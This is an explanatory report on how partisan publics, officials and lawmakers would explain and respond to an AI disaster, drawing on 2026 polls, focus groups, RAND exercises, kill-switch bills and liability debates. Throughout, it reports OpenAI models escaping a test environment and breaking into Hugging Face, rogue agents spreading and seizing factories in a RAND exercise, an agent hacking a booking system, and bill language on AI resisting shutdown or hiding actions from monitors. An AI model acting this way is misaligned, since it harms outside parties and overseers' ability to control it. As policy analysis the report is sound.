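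Few questions have such an obvious answer, so researchers usually try to make people more honest or more careful and see whether the gap between the parties shrinks. They may pay for correct answers, ask people to promise to be truthful, or let them vent their opinion of a politician in a separate question. A reanalysis of 44 American studies, covering 242 questions, found that the parties' answers differed on average by 19 per cent of the scale. With these measures in place, the difference fell by about a quarter, to about 14 per cent.

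Paying people for correct answers removed about a third of the bias, more than any other common method. Some of that reduction could be artificial, because payment may also lead people to guess what the researcher wants to hear. Asking people to be honest removed only about 2 points.

If a quarter of the invented poll's 30-point gap between the governing party's supporters and the opposition's were expressive, the gap would shrink to about 22 or 23 points. This is a rough guide because the proportion varied between studies. On COVID-19, the subject closest to a disaster, the reanalysis found some of the weakest evidence of expressive responding. So Leal and Musgrave's conclusion that party differences over cyberattacks looked like cheerleading may not apply to other disasters.

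Scholars also disagree about how respondents arrive at their answers. Some people may knowingly give a false answer, as some presumably did with the photographs. Others may decide on the spot, remembering whatever suits their party. These hasty answers could still matter in politics, because voters may judge a minister just as hastily. Both theories predict more expressive responding among strong partisans and the well educated, but the reanalysis found no clear sign of either pattern.

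A sincere belief may also have little influence on how people vote. Some political scientists argue that people use factual claims as interchangeable justifications for loyalties that hardly change. On this view, convincing an opposition voter that the relay failed by accident would not win the government a vote, because the voter would find another reason to oppose it.

### Where American parties stood on AI in 2026

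By the spring of 2026, Republicans had become friendlier to AI companies than Democrats were. In the annual survey of company reputations that Axios and the Harris Poll published that May, OpenAI's score was 12 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats, up from 1 point in 2024. The gap had also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. Anthropic was the exception, with a gap of 1 point and a much higher overall rank than OpenAI. It had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against using its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons.

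The parties differed much less over whether AI was dangerous. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a University of Wisconsin-Madison survey of 2,519 adults, conducted in October 2025. Almost half of each party's supporters rated AI's risk to society at one of the two highest of five levels. The survey took place seven months before the reputation survey appeared, so opinion may have shifted. The two results can also both be right, since a person can like OpenAI and still think its products are risky.

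The table compares the parties on several questions and includes results from Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters.

| Question | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI carries one of the two highest levels of risk for society (Eom and colleagues) | 49% | 47% | 2 points |
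| Safety matters more than innovation in AI (*Trump and AI*) | 80% | 73% | 7 points |
| AI will harm their own career opportunities and wages (Axios) | 40% | 32% | 8 points |
| Their opinion of AI has improved in the past year (Axios) | 35% | 44% | 9 points |
| AI needs more regulation (Navigator Research) | 74% | 61% | 13 points |
| Trump puts safety before innovation (*Trump and AI*) | 3% | 28% | 25 points |
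| They approve of Trump's handling of AI policy (*Trump and AI*) | 4% | 40% | 36 points |

The parties differ modestly over AI itself, and much more when a question names the president. Even so, 42 per cent of Republicans were not sure whether they approved of Trump's AI policy, so many had not yet formed a view that party loyalty would lead them to defend. Republicans and Democrats might therefore start with similar fears about AI after a disaster, but divide over whether the administration should have prevented it.

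Republicans were the political group most likely to trust businesses to use AI responsibly, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). But only 35 per cent of them did, down from 41 per cent a year earlier, the largest drop of any group.

Concern about China divided voters more than concern about AI itself. In a Politico poll, 63 per cent of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, according to *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026). They were split over whether to slow down and risk falling behind other countries, and Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead. A disaster that looked like China's work would appeal to that concern. Nearly nine in ten adults in a Gallup poll already thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years, according to Semafor's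 *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025).

The rogue AI account would meet more resistance. In the Wisconsin survey, about 42 per cent agreed that generative AI systems, such as ChatGPT, can only do what humans tell them to do, while 33 per cent disagreed. Anyone who agrees will look for the human who gave the order. Yet 65 per cent agreed that such systems should be held responsible for the consequences of their decisions, so some people must hold both views or have given little thought to either. Eom and colleagues asked these questions nine months before the Hugging Face breach, which may have changed some minds.

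Trump did not give his supporters a consistent position to follow. On 14 September 2026, the Associated Press reported that he had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". In early November, he told Reuters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China. Later that month, Bloomberg quoted him telling foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The poll of likely voters took place on 15 and 16 September, just after the "hoax" remark, and nearly three-quarters of Republicans still put safety first. The remark evidently had not persuaded most of them that AI was safe, though many may not have heard it.

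Neither party had a secure lead on AI during the campaign for the November congressional elections. Rothschild's *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (2026) reported a New York Times/Siena poll in which voters trusted Republicans slightly more to handle AI. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found a significant Democratic advantage. But Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found that 71 per cent of voters preferred candidates who supported stricter safeguards on AI. A Reuters/Ipsos poll, summarised in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026), found that most voters thought both the administration and Congress were taking the risks too lightly.

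Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. The AI policy publication Transformer judged that AI as an issue had decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, so the result is weak evidence of which party voters would believe after an AI disaster.

### Focus groups that heard about the breach

Engagious, a consulting firm that tests political messages, studied how conservatives and liberals reacted to the story of the Hugging Face breach. It wanted to find a persuasive case for AI safety rules. In July and August 2026 it ran two rounds of dial tests, in which people turn a dial to show their reaction as they listen to a script. The groups were conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

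The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, had warned of it. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For the second round, the firm replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of how OpenAI's models had escaped their test environment and hacked another company. This time both groups found the danger plausible. Most participants had never heard of the breach, and many were horrified.

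The change fits the worked example about trust. A listener who thinks AI executives exaggerate to promote their products learns little from an executive's warning, but that suspicion is no reason to discount an actual break-in. Most participants in the groups still hadn't heard of the breach weeks later, though it had dominated discussion among people who follow AI, so they had no party line on it to repeat.

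The tests are weak evidence of how large the effect was. Focus groups are small, and Engagious changed other parts of the script between rounds. It dropped the claim that AI makes people dumber, which had worked poorly, and argued instead that AI is dehumanising. It also acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction, and participants responded by mentioning *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Any of these changes could have made the second script more persuasive.

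Participants also heard about the breach from a single source that wanted to alarm them. A separate script made the optimistic case for AI, but Engagious describes no version in which a politician or a company blamed the breach on a badly designed test. The results suggest that both sides can accept the rogue AI account when nobody they trust disputes it, but after a disaster somebody they trust almost certainly would dispute it.

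Some differences between the groups remained. Conservatives worried more than liberals about China obtaining advanced chips, and some conservative men feared that nothing would restrain China if the United States regulated itself. Conservatives accepted specific rules more readily than "more regulation" in general. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government could enforce them competently.

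### Which account would suit whom

No poll covered here measured which explanation of an AI disaster each group would prefer. The preferences described below are inferred from the groups' positions and interests, and could easily be different in a particular disaster.

A president's party usually has reason to prefer a cause outside the government's control. With a Republican in the White House, blaming a foreign attack would suit many Republicans, especially if the suspect were China, because it would support the case for staying ahead in AI. Blaming someone who misused AI would also direct anger at a criminal instead of at light regulation. But a foreign attack can embarrass a government that failed to stop it, and Trump twice cast doubt on evidence that Russia had hacked American targets. A president who wanted good relations with the accused state might prefer to call the disaster an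 accident.

Democrats could use either the rogue AI account or an accident account that stressed a company's carelessness to argue that the administration should have regulated AI. They would probably favor these accounts less if they held the presidency. The company involved might also matter. Republicans think better of OpenAI than Democrats do, so they might be slower to believe that it was negligent. The administration's quarrel with Anthropic could make officials quicker to accuse that company.

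The developer of the AI involved would usually benefit if people blamed misuse or a foreign attack, because the public could then punish someone else. Blaming a rogue AI is riskier for the developer because it could lead to demands to stop building such systems, though it also makes the product look capable. Critics noticed both effects in OpenAI's July 2026 announcement. Rival developers would rather blame one competitor's poor precautions, which would protect their own reputations and the industry's freedom to keep building AI.

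Campaigners who fear human extinction would find the rogue AI account the most useful, because it is the danger they have warned about. An account that blamed misuse would help campaigners who want companies to stop releasing models that anybody can download. Neither group would gain much from a finding of ordinary human error, such as a contractor connecting the wrong cable.

A government accused of a foreign attack would welcome any other explanation for the disaster. If it were guilty, blaming a rogue AI would be particularly useful, because that would explain the traces the AI left without leaving anyone to retaliate against. An innocent government would also have reason to blame a rogue AI, so others could learn little from a denial. If the AI were American, a rival government could also blame the United States, as Chinese officials did when they suggested that COVID-19 came from there.

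A group's motive for promoting an account is a reason to give its word less weight, but the account may still be true. By the same reasoning, an admission that harms the speaker deserves more weight. Suppose people think a developer would confess that its AI had acted without orders 30 per cent of the time if the AI had done so, but only 1 per cent of the time if it had not. A confession would raise their belief that the AI acted without orders from 50 to 97 per cent, a far larger increase than the agency's endorsement produced in either group. A confession is less convincing if the developer could be admitting to one failure to hide a worse one, such as an employee who had deliberately ordered the attack.

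## What each account leads people to demand

Groups argue over what caused a disaster partly because they want different responses to it. After the hypothetical power failure, a woman who thought the AI agent had acted without orders might want the government to switch off every similar system. Her neighbour, who blamed a foreign state, might want the country's AI companies to build better systems faster.

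### What follows from each account

People who accept the rogue AI account blame the AI system, and many would also blame the company that built it. Other copies of the system could do the same thing, so these people have reason to demand that the developer shut those copies down and that companies stop work on more capable systems. They also have reason to want cooperation with rival states, because an AI that can copy itself between computers can cross borders. Retaliation makes little sense if no government ordered the attack, and winning a race to build stronger AI looks less attractive if the winner can't control it.

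People who accept the misuse account blame the extortionist. They demand that the police catch him and that AI companies check who their customers are, refuse dangerous requests and keep their most capable models away from the public. This account weakens the case for a general halt, because millions of people who use the same model for ordinary work will ask why they should lose it over one man's crime.

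If people blame a foreign state, they may want sanctions, a retaliatory cyberattack or military action. The experiments on cyberattacks suggest that supporters of both parties want similar retaliation once they accept that a foreign state is responsible. Many would also want faster AI development, as Americans wanted more spending on science after Sputnik. They would see halting AI development at home as surrender, and cooperating with the accused state as even worse.

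People who accept the accident account would blame a careless company or official, or nobody. The victims' families would want compensation, and engineers would want to repair the relay and set standards for similar ones. This account gives people no foreign enemy to punish and little reason to stop a whole industry.

| Account | Culprit | Demands it supports | Demands it weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
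| Rogue AI | The AI system, and often its developer | Halts, shutdown powers, cooperation with rival states | Retaliation, a faster AI race, prosecution of users |
| Misuse | A criminal or other user | Prosecution, customer checks, limits on access to models | A general halt, retaliation against a state |
| Foreign attack | Another government | Sanctions, retaliation, stronger defences, often faster AI development | A halt at home, cooperation with the accused state |
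| Accident | A careless company or official, or nobody | Compensation, safety standards, inspections, repairs | Retaliation, long prison sentences, a general halt |

These pairings are only tendencies. Someone who blames an extortionist may still want a halt, because the extortionist could not have opened the breakers without the AI. People who accept the same account can also disagree about whom to punish. For example, people who blamed a laboratory for COVID-19 disagreed about whether to punish China or American officials.

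### An attack with no known author

In an exercise run by RAND, an American research organisation, officials and analysts chose a response to an AI disaster before they knew who had caused it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise, called Robot Insurgency, held over two months from spring 2025. The 50 participants were 17 current or former government officials, some of whom had held very senior posts, and 33 analysts from RAND and other organisations. In each two-hour run, participants played the senior officials who advise the American president on national security.

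The exercise began with a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power networks. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries reported similar attacks. Nobody knew who was responsible. The participants discussed what to recommend. The scenario then moved forward a week, and they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading through computers worldwide and had begun to take over factories, for no known reason.

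In the first half, the participants' advice depended on whom they suspected. If China had attacked, they considered it an act of war and wanted a forceful response to deter it from moving against Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the AI spread further. They thought these responses were incompatible, since the United States could hardly mobilise its forces against China while asking for its close cooperation.

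Confronting China and cooperating with it are both risky. If the president confronted China and an AI turned out to be responsible, the United States would have antagonised the government whose help it most needed. If the president cooperated and China turned out to be responsible, American officials might have shown the attacker how their defences worked. Waiting for better evidence is also risky, because the AI could spread in the meantime. The participants were not inclined to wait. They said uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive action.

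All four groups wanted better ways to find out quickly who was behind an AI-enabled attack. Participants also asked for a way to tell an accident from a deliberate attack, and for a private channel, set up in advance, for discussing rogue AI with China. They also wanted ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the chaos. Cooperation and deterrence are therefore partly compatible, although a government would struggle to pursue both at the same time.

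### What they would do whoever was responsible

The participants also looked for attribution-agnostic measures, which are worth taking whichever account is true. They suggested strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

Such measures are possible because people can know how a disaster happened without knowing who caused it. After the invented power failure, the power company can replace the contractor's password, limit what each contractor can access and check its other relays before anyone finds out whether the agent had orders. These steps would make the next attack harder for an extortionist, a spy or an AI acting without orders.

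They can still be expensive or risky. Isolating a data centre could cut off a hospital that depends on it. The participants did not know which infrastructure was most vulnerable, and doubted that the government could shut down selected systems without shutting down many others. Two groups discussed whether to build shutdown switches into machines, and worried about security and civil rights. A switch that lets the government stop every delivery robot in a city would be a tempting target for hackers.

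The measures might also be too weak. Many participants thought that once a rogue AI had spread as far as the one in the exercise, an effective response might be nearly impossible. They had more confidence in advance preparations, such as backup systems for finance, food and health care. In every run, at least some participants also wanted to develop AI quickly for cyberdefence. So even officials facing an attack by AI might want more AI, as the pessimists about warning shots predicted.

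Role-play has limits as evidence. RAND chose many of the participants because they worked on AI policy or national security, and they may think of Taiwan sooner than most voters would. The organisers prepared the options that participants discussed and changed the story slightly between runs. Smith and colleagues drew their findings from notes of the discussions and do not give the number of people who favoured each response. The exercise also supplied a definite culprit after one week, which real investigators may be unable to do. The exercise is good evidence that experienced officials see some responses as incompatible, but it reveals little about what the public would demand. Only two of the groups chose to discuss the public's reaction, and they could not agree whether civilians should help by destroying suspicious machines.

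### When the culprit is known

In two later sets of RAND exercises, the participants knew much more about the cause and still disagreed about the remedy. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), a report in the same series, describes ten runs with 119 participants. In the scenario, someone accidentally released an AI-generated virus, causing a pandemic, while several states and other groups raced to obtain similar weapons. One of the main issues was whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. The participants' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. This is another attribution-agnostic measure, because spotting an unusual illness early is useful whether the virus came from a market, a laboratory or an enemy.

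*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises, held in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks, which was plainly misuse. But the government had funded FlowGPT's developer and promoted it as a national champion, so if ministers restricted the model, they would be admitting their own failure and harming the company.

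The organisers then introduced an open-weight rival that was just as capable and had few safeguards, so ministers could no longer solve the problem by pressuring FlowGPT's developer. Limits on access are the main way to prevent misuse, but they work only while somebody controls access.

The European officials also lost time debating whether they faced a national crisis or an ordinary crime wave. Afterwards they wanted governments to agree on thresholds in advance, review their cyberdefences and learn to assess AI models without relying on the developer. These measures would help whatever caused the next disaster. The two sets of exercises suggest that confirming the culprit would remove some of the disagreement after a disaster, but people would still argue about who made the act possible.

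### The AI Kill Switch Act

The real demands that followed the July 2026 breach were similarly varied, although OpenAI had confessed. On 23 July, two days after the confession, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill in the House of Representatives and cited the breach in its support. But they had chosen their remedy before they heard of the breach. Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) notes that the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face told anyone about the intruder. Disasters may often give politicians a reason to press for something they already wanted.

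The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their most powerful systems. It covers systems whose training used more than $100 million of computing, if the company sells access to them and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. After a "covered incident", the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the company to restrict or shut down the system. A company that disobeyed could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

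A covered incident can be any of four things:

- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or costs at least $100 million
- interference by the system with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from whoever is monitoring it
- loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

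None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the July breach began in such a test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) adds that one of the models was unreleased, while the bill concerns systems that companies offer to others. The bill might therefore not cover the incident its sponsors use to promote it. A lawyer could argue that it does, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in "a controlled environment" and OpenAI's models had left theirs. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so the company's lawyers could reply that the exemption still applies.

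Some exclusion for tests is justified. Testers try to provoke bad behaviour so that developers can correct it, and they would be less willing to look for it if every success could lead to a shutdown order. Excluding only tests confined to the developer's own computers would protect this work, while a break-in at another company could still lead to an order.

The bill would also require officials to settle part of the dispute over the cause before they acted. If the invented power failure happened in the United States, its 43 deaths would exceed the threshold of 10, but the Secretary would also have to find that the developer or operator had not intended the agent's conduct. That finding would be simple on the rogue AI account, but on the misuse account it could depend on whether the extortionist counts as an "operator", which the bill does not define. If a foreign intelligence service had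 run an open-weight model on its own computers, no American company could switch it off.

Some supporters present the bill as a way to develop AI faster. In the announcement from Rep. Lieu's office, Mark Beall, president of The AI Policy Network, said, "Brakes are the reason cars go fast". That argument could attract people who do not expect AI to go rogue, or who worry more about China.

In late November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted Congress to pass it before newly elected members took their seats in January. Otherwise, the bill would lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

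### The other bills

Senators had proposed remedies by September. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Kennedy, a Republican, planned a measure requiring developers to build in a way to shut their systems down. Bernie Sanders had a bill to ban superintelligence, and the Republican Josh Hawley had introduced a bipartisan bill on national security, civil liberties and jobs. Senators in both parties expected none of these measures to advance. Two months after the breach, which evidently had not spurred Congress to act, the Democrat Mark Warner told the Associated Press, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment."

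By 4 December, the prospects for legislation had improved. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three broader proposals. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The table compares them with the AI Kill Switch Act.

| Proposal | Main remedy | Accounts that would support it | Position in early December 2026 |
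|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Shutdown orders after an incident | Mainly rogue AI | In a House committee, with sponsors from both parties |
| SAFE AI Act | Government testers inside companies, limits on how fast abilities grow, liability for unintended actions | Rogue AI and accident | A discussion draft with one Republican backer |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model | Rogue AI, misuse and accident | A new Senate bill from Adam Schiff, a Democrat |
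| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Testing by independent organisations, without binding federal safety standards | Any account that involves a commercial AI model | Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has revised it; the Republican who co-led the original has not joined |

The SAFE AI Act combines remedies suited to several accounts of a disaster's cause. Someone who blames a rogue AI can support the bill's limits on AI's growing abilities, and someone who blames a careless company can support the bill's liability rules. Combining remedies can also lose votes, since a legislator who likes the liability rules may reject the limits. Most of the measures would take effect after 18 months, but the government could order emergency halts almost immediately.

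Campaigners with different concerns have also agreed on some demands. On 16 September, groups worried about human extinction, consumer organisations and the Institute for Family Studies signed a letter to the Senate's leaders, published by ARI (2026), a group that campaigns for AI regulation. They asked for binding safety standards set by the government and compulsory independent audits. They cited both AI models that escape human oversight and companies that release products which endanger users, so they did not have to decide which mattered more. Public Citizen, a consumer group that signed the letter, separately cited the July breach and hackers' misuse of Claude to argue for similar enforceable standards.

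The Trump administration says it opposes robust regulation, but Hashim and colleagues report that its AI task force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

### The campaign for open models

Limits on access are a common response to misuse, but some companies argued after the breach that such limits would leave victims defenceless. According to Cybersecurity Dive, 76 companies published a letter in favour of open-weight models on 24 July, and three days later 37 companies launched an alliance with a similar aim. Both groups were reacting partly to the rapid progress of Chinese open-weight models and to the possibility that the American government would restrict such models.

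Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* concedes that a developer loses control of a model once it releases the weights, and that altered versions are hard to trace, but argues that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, draws the opposite conclusion from the same loss of control. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports his argument that capable open-weight models become harder to control because nobody can recall or update them.

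The companies' best example is Hugging Face, which turned to the Chinese model GLM-5.2 after American models refused to analyse the attack. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) uses this to argue against banning Chinese models outright, since a ban would have left an American company less able to defend itself. Running the model on its own computers also let Hugging Face keep the stolen passwords in the logs private, as *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* explains.

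But this shows only that defenders need capable models, not that everyone should have them. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders wider access to its models. That would deal with the refusals, though a company might still dislike sending its passwords to another firm. Nvidia also sells the chips people need to run their own models, so it gains if more of them do.

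Amodei's side can also cite the breach as evidence. The escaped models belonged to OpenAI, which could stop them once it knew what they were doing. If they had been open-weight models running on somebody else's computers, OpenAI could not have stopped them. Both sides could therefore argue from the same well-documented incident without disputing the facts.

### Crime, carelessness and who pays

People who saw the breach as carelessness wanted to know whether OpenAI had broken the law. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue that the company could face charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. One part of that law covers a person who intentionally gets into a computer without permission and "recklessly causes damage". The three lawyers think a prosecutor could call it reckless to switch off a hacking model's safeguards and leave the model a route to the internet.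 They think a case could be made whether people described the breach as a rogue AI or as human arrogance.

The weakness of this argument is that recklessness applies only to the damage. The prosecutor would still have to show that somebody meant to get into Hugging Face's computers, which was already the main obstacle to charging OpenAI. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no court has decided how to judge intent when an AI does the hacking. Their firm also advises companies that fear such charges, so it has a reason to emphasise the risk. In eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told AFP that a criminal case would probably fail. He thinks prosecutors would need to show that the company was almost certain a crime would occur and went ahead anyway.

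A lawsuit for damages would be easier to win, but the law has a gap here as well. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, points out that OpenAI would have been liable if one of its employees had broken into Hugging Face in the course of the job. The law does not yet treat an AI agent like an employee, so the victim would usually have to prove negligence, meaning the company failed to take reasonable care. The SAFE AI Act would close the gap by making developers liable for unintended actions that harm outsiders.

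*Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) proposes strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm no matter how careful it was. American courts already apply this rule to a few activities, such as blasting with dynamite, that remain dangerous even when people take every precaution. Porcaro would let a victim recover the whole loss from either the company hosting the AI or the person using it.

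Under strict liability, the families affected by the power failure would not have to prove whether the agent had strayed from its task or the company had tested it badly, because the company would pay either way. They would still need to know whose AI it was. People who blamed an extortionist or a foreign state might think it unfair to make the company pay for someone else's decision, especially if nobody could collect from the culprit.

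Courts may not accept the proposal. Porcaro admits that they have usually reserved strict liability for activities that threaten physical harm. The power failure caused such harm, but the breach did not. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), Calo says courts are unlikely to apply strict liability to AI if they consider it socially useful. But he expects negligence cases to become easier, because a company can no longer say that nobody could have foreseen an AI agent breaking into another firm.

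Responsibility will be harder to divide when ordinary users are involved. Axios describes an Australian who asked an AI agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer. The user had not asked it to break the law, and the model's developer, the company that adapted it and the company that hosted it could each blame the others.

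At the end of July, Hugging Face's chief executive said the company would not sue OpenAI for the time being, and two days later he asked lawmakers to create rules for such cases. By mid-August, more than a dozen state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to keep its documents about the breach. That request was useful whatever the attorneys general decided, because the documents could support a criminal case, a lawsuit or a finding that OpenAI had done nothing illegal.

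### Could any remedy win a majority?

Suppose that after the hypothetical power failure, 30 per cent of the public blame a rogue AI, 25 per cent misuse, 25 per cent a foreign attack and 20 per cent an accident. If each group supports only its own remedy, the most popular is a halt to AI development, with 30 per cent, well short of a majority. But if 60 per cent of every group would also support an inspection of all contractors' access to the grid, the inspection would have majority support, and twice as much as the halt.

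People can support more than one remedy. If everyone who blames a rogue AI wants a halt, a halt starts with 30 per cent support and needs about 29 per cent of everyone else to reach a majority. Retaliation starts with 25 per cent, so it needs just over a third of everyone else. The table shows one invented pattern of support. Each remedy's total is the sum of each group's support multiplied by that group's share of the public.

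| Remedy | Rogue AI group (30%) | Misuse group (25%) | Foreign attack group (25%) | Accident group (20%) | Whole public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt AI development | 100% | 20% | 20% | 30% | 46% |
| Prosecute users and limit access | 40% | 100% | 60% | 30% | 58% |
| Retaliate against the suspected state | 10% | 20% | 100% | 5% | 34% |
| Make the company pay and repair the grid | 80% | 40% | 20% | 100% | 59% |
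| Inspect contractors' access | 75% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 78% |

Three remedies now have majority support, and two of them began as the demand of a single group. The halt is only a few points short of a majority. Real support for it could be higher, because people may want slower AI development for reasons unrelated to the disaster. A poll for Transformer, which Hashim and colleagues write for, found that voters wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown.

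The government could carry out all three popular remedies at once, since prosecuting an extortionist does not prevent it from inspecting contractors. Overlapping support is less helpful when the remedies conflict. If 55 per cent of the public wanted to confront China and 55 per cent wanted to cooperate with it, at least 10 per cent would want both, and the president would still have to choose between the two policies.

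A remedy can also go ahead without majority support. In the United States, a president can order a cyberattack quickly and in secret, but a lasting halt to AI development would probably need a new law. If the public were divided, the response might therefore depend on what leaders could order most easily. Retaliation could happen with the support of 34 per cent of the public while a halt failed with 46 per cent.

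The inspection has a different weakness, because politicians could require it, say they had dealt with the disaster and do nothing more. That would leave an extortionist free if one had used the agent, or leave the same model running on other customers' computers if the agent had acted without orders.

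## Investigations that opposing sides might accept

If the government blamed the hypothetical power failure on a foreign state, the opposition might suspect a political motive, and the accused state would deny responsibility. An investigator could persuade some of the doubters, but only if it had access to the evidence, was independent of both the accuser and the accused, published its reasoning, and reported before people had made up their minds. These aims often conflict, because the best evidence usually belongs to a suspect and a thorough inquiry takes time.

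### What people say makes information factual

AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) reports a survey of 1,036 American adults conducted in July and August. Asked about information they considered factual, 71 per cent said it was extremely or very important that it include an explanation of how it was gathered. Only 21 per cent said the same about agreeing with it.

People also trusted some sources more than others. Sixty per cent were very likely to consider information factual if it was based on data, 49 per cent if scientists had verified it and 39 per cent if it came from a non-partisan source. Only 19 per cent were very likely to do so if federal agencies had verified it, 13 per cent if a business had and 9 per cent if an AI had. After an AI disaster, the first explanations would probably come from the government and the developer, two of the least trusted sources.

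These answers describe how people think they judge facts. Few would admit to preferring information that suits their views, but the experiments on party loyalty found that many people interpret facts in their own party's favour. "Based on data" also does little to settle a dispute when both sides have data, as they do in the argument over COVID-19.

Trust in government investigators depends heavily on who is president. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share of Republicans with at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies rose from 26 to 49 per cent, while the share of Democrats fell from 72 to 41 per cent. About a quarter of the public thought that agency employees' political beliefs greatly influenced government information, but about half thought the president's did. An agency that the president could not easily direct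 might therefore keep more of its credibility when the other party won the presidency.

### Air accidents, where the cause comes before the blame

Under international aviation rules, the only purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent more accidents. Courts decide blame and liability. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes, and the law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. An airline can therefore accept the board's conclusions without victims' lawyers being able to use the report against it in those lawsuits.

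After a plane crash, the manufacturer and the airline send engineers to help collect the facts because they know the aircraft best. They may also be at fault, so the NTSB's own staff write the analysis. Countries with a stake in the crash can send representatives and have their disagreements attached to the final report. Investigators normally issue a preliminary report within 30 days, which gives the public some facts long before anyone is sure of the cause.

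Those blamed by an investigation may still reject its findings. In October 1999, EgyptAir flight 990 crashed into the Atlantic off Massachusetts, killing all 217 people aboard, and Egypt asked the NTSB to lead the inquiry. The board concluded that a co-pilot's control inputs had caused the crash, but did not determine why he made them. Egyptian officials rejected this conclusion and argued that a mechanical fault was responsible. Many people inferred suicide, although the board had avoided the word. Similarly, if a report found that an AI agent had opened the breakers without instructions, the developer's critics would read it as a verdict on the developer.

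Aircraft also carry recorders that engineers design for investigators. AI developers decide for themselves what to record and how long to keep it.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

In 2021, President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board to investigate major hacks as the NTSB investigates crashes. Its members were government officials and private security experts. It could not compel anyone to give evidence, and it never reviewed the SolarWinds hack, although Biden's order had made that its first task.

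The board's best-known report was about Chinese hackers who broke into Microsoft's email service in 2023 and read the messages of senior American officials. In 2024 the board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. It also criticised Microsoft for leaving an unproven explanation of the theft on its website for months. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress that the company accepted responsibility for every problem in the report.

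Microsoft had good reason to be conciliatory, since the American government is a major customer. Still, the report is a useful precedent for cases with more than one culprit. The board blamed a foreign state for the attack and an American company for making it possible, so readers did not have to choose between them.

In January 2025, as President Trump returned to office, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members along with those of its other advisory committees. The board had been investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies. Four Democratic senators asked the department that year to re-establish it. Two lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI, writing about the Hugging Face breach in September 2026, could find no government agency with both the mandate and the expertise to investigate it, according to Common Dreams' *'Urgency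 Is Real'*.

### Flight MH17, where the accused never accepted the finding

On 17 July 2014, a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, where Russian-backed separatists were fighting the Ukrainian army. All 298 people aboard died, most of them Dutch.

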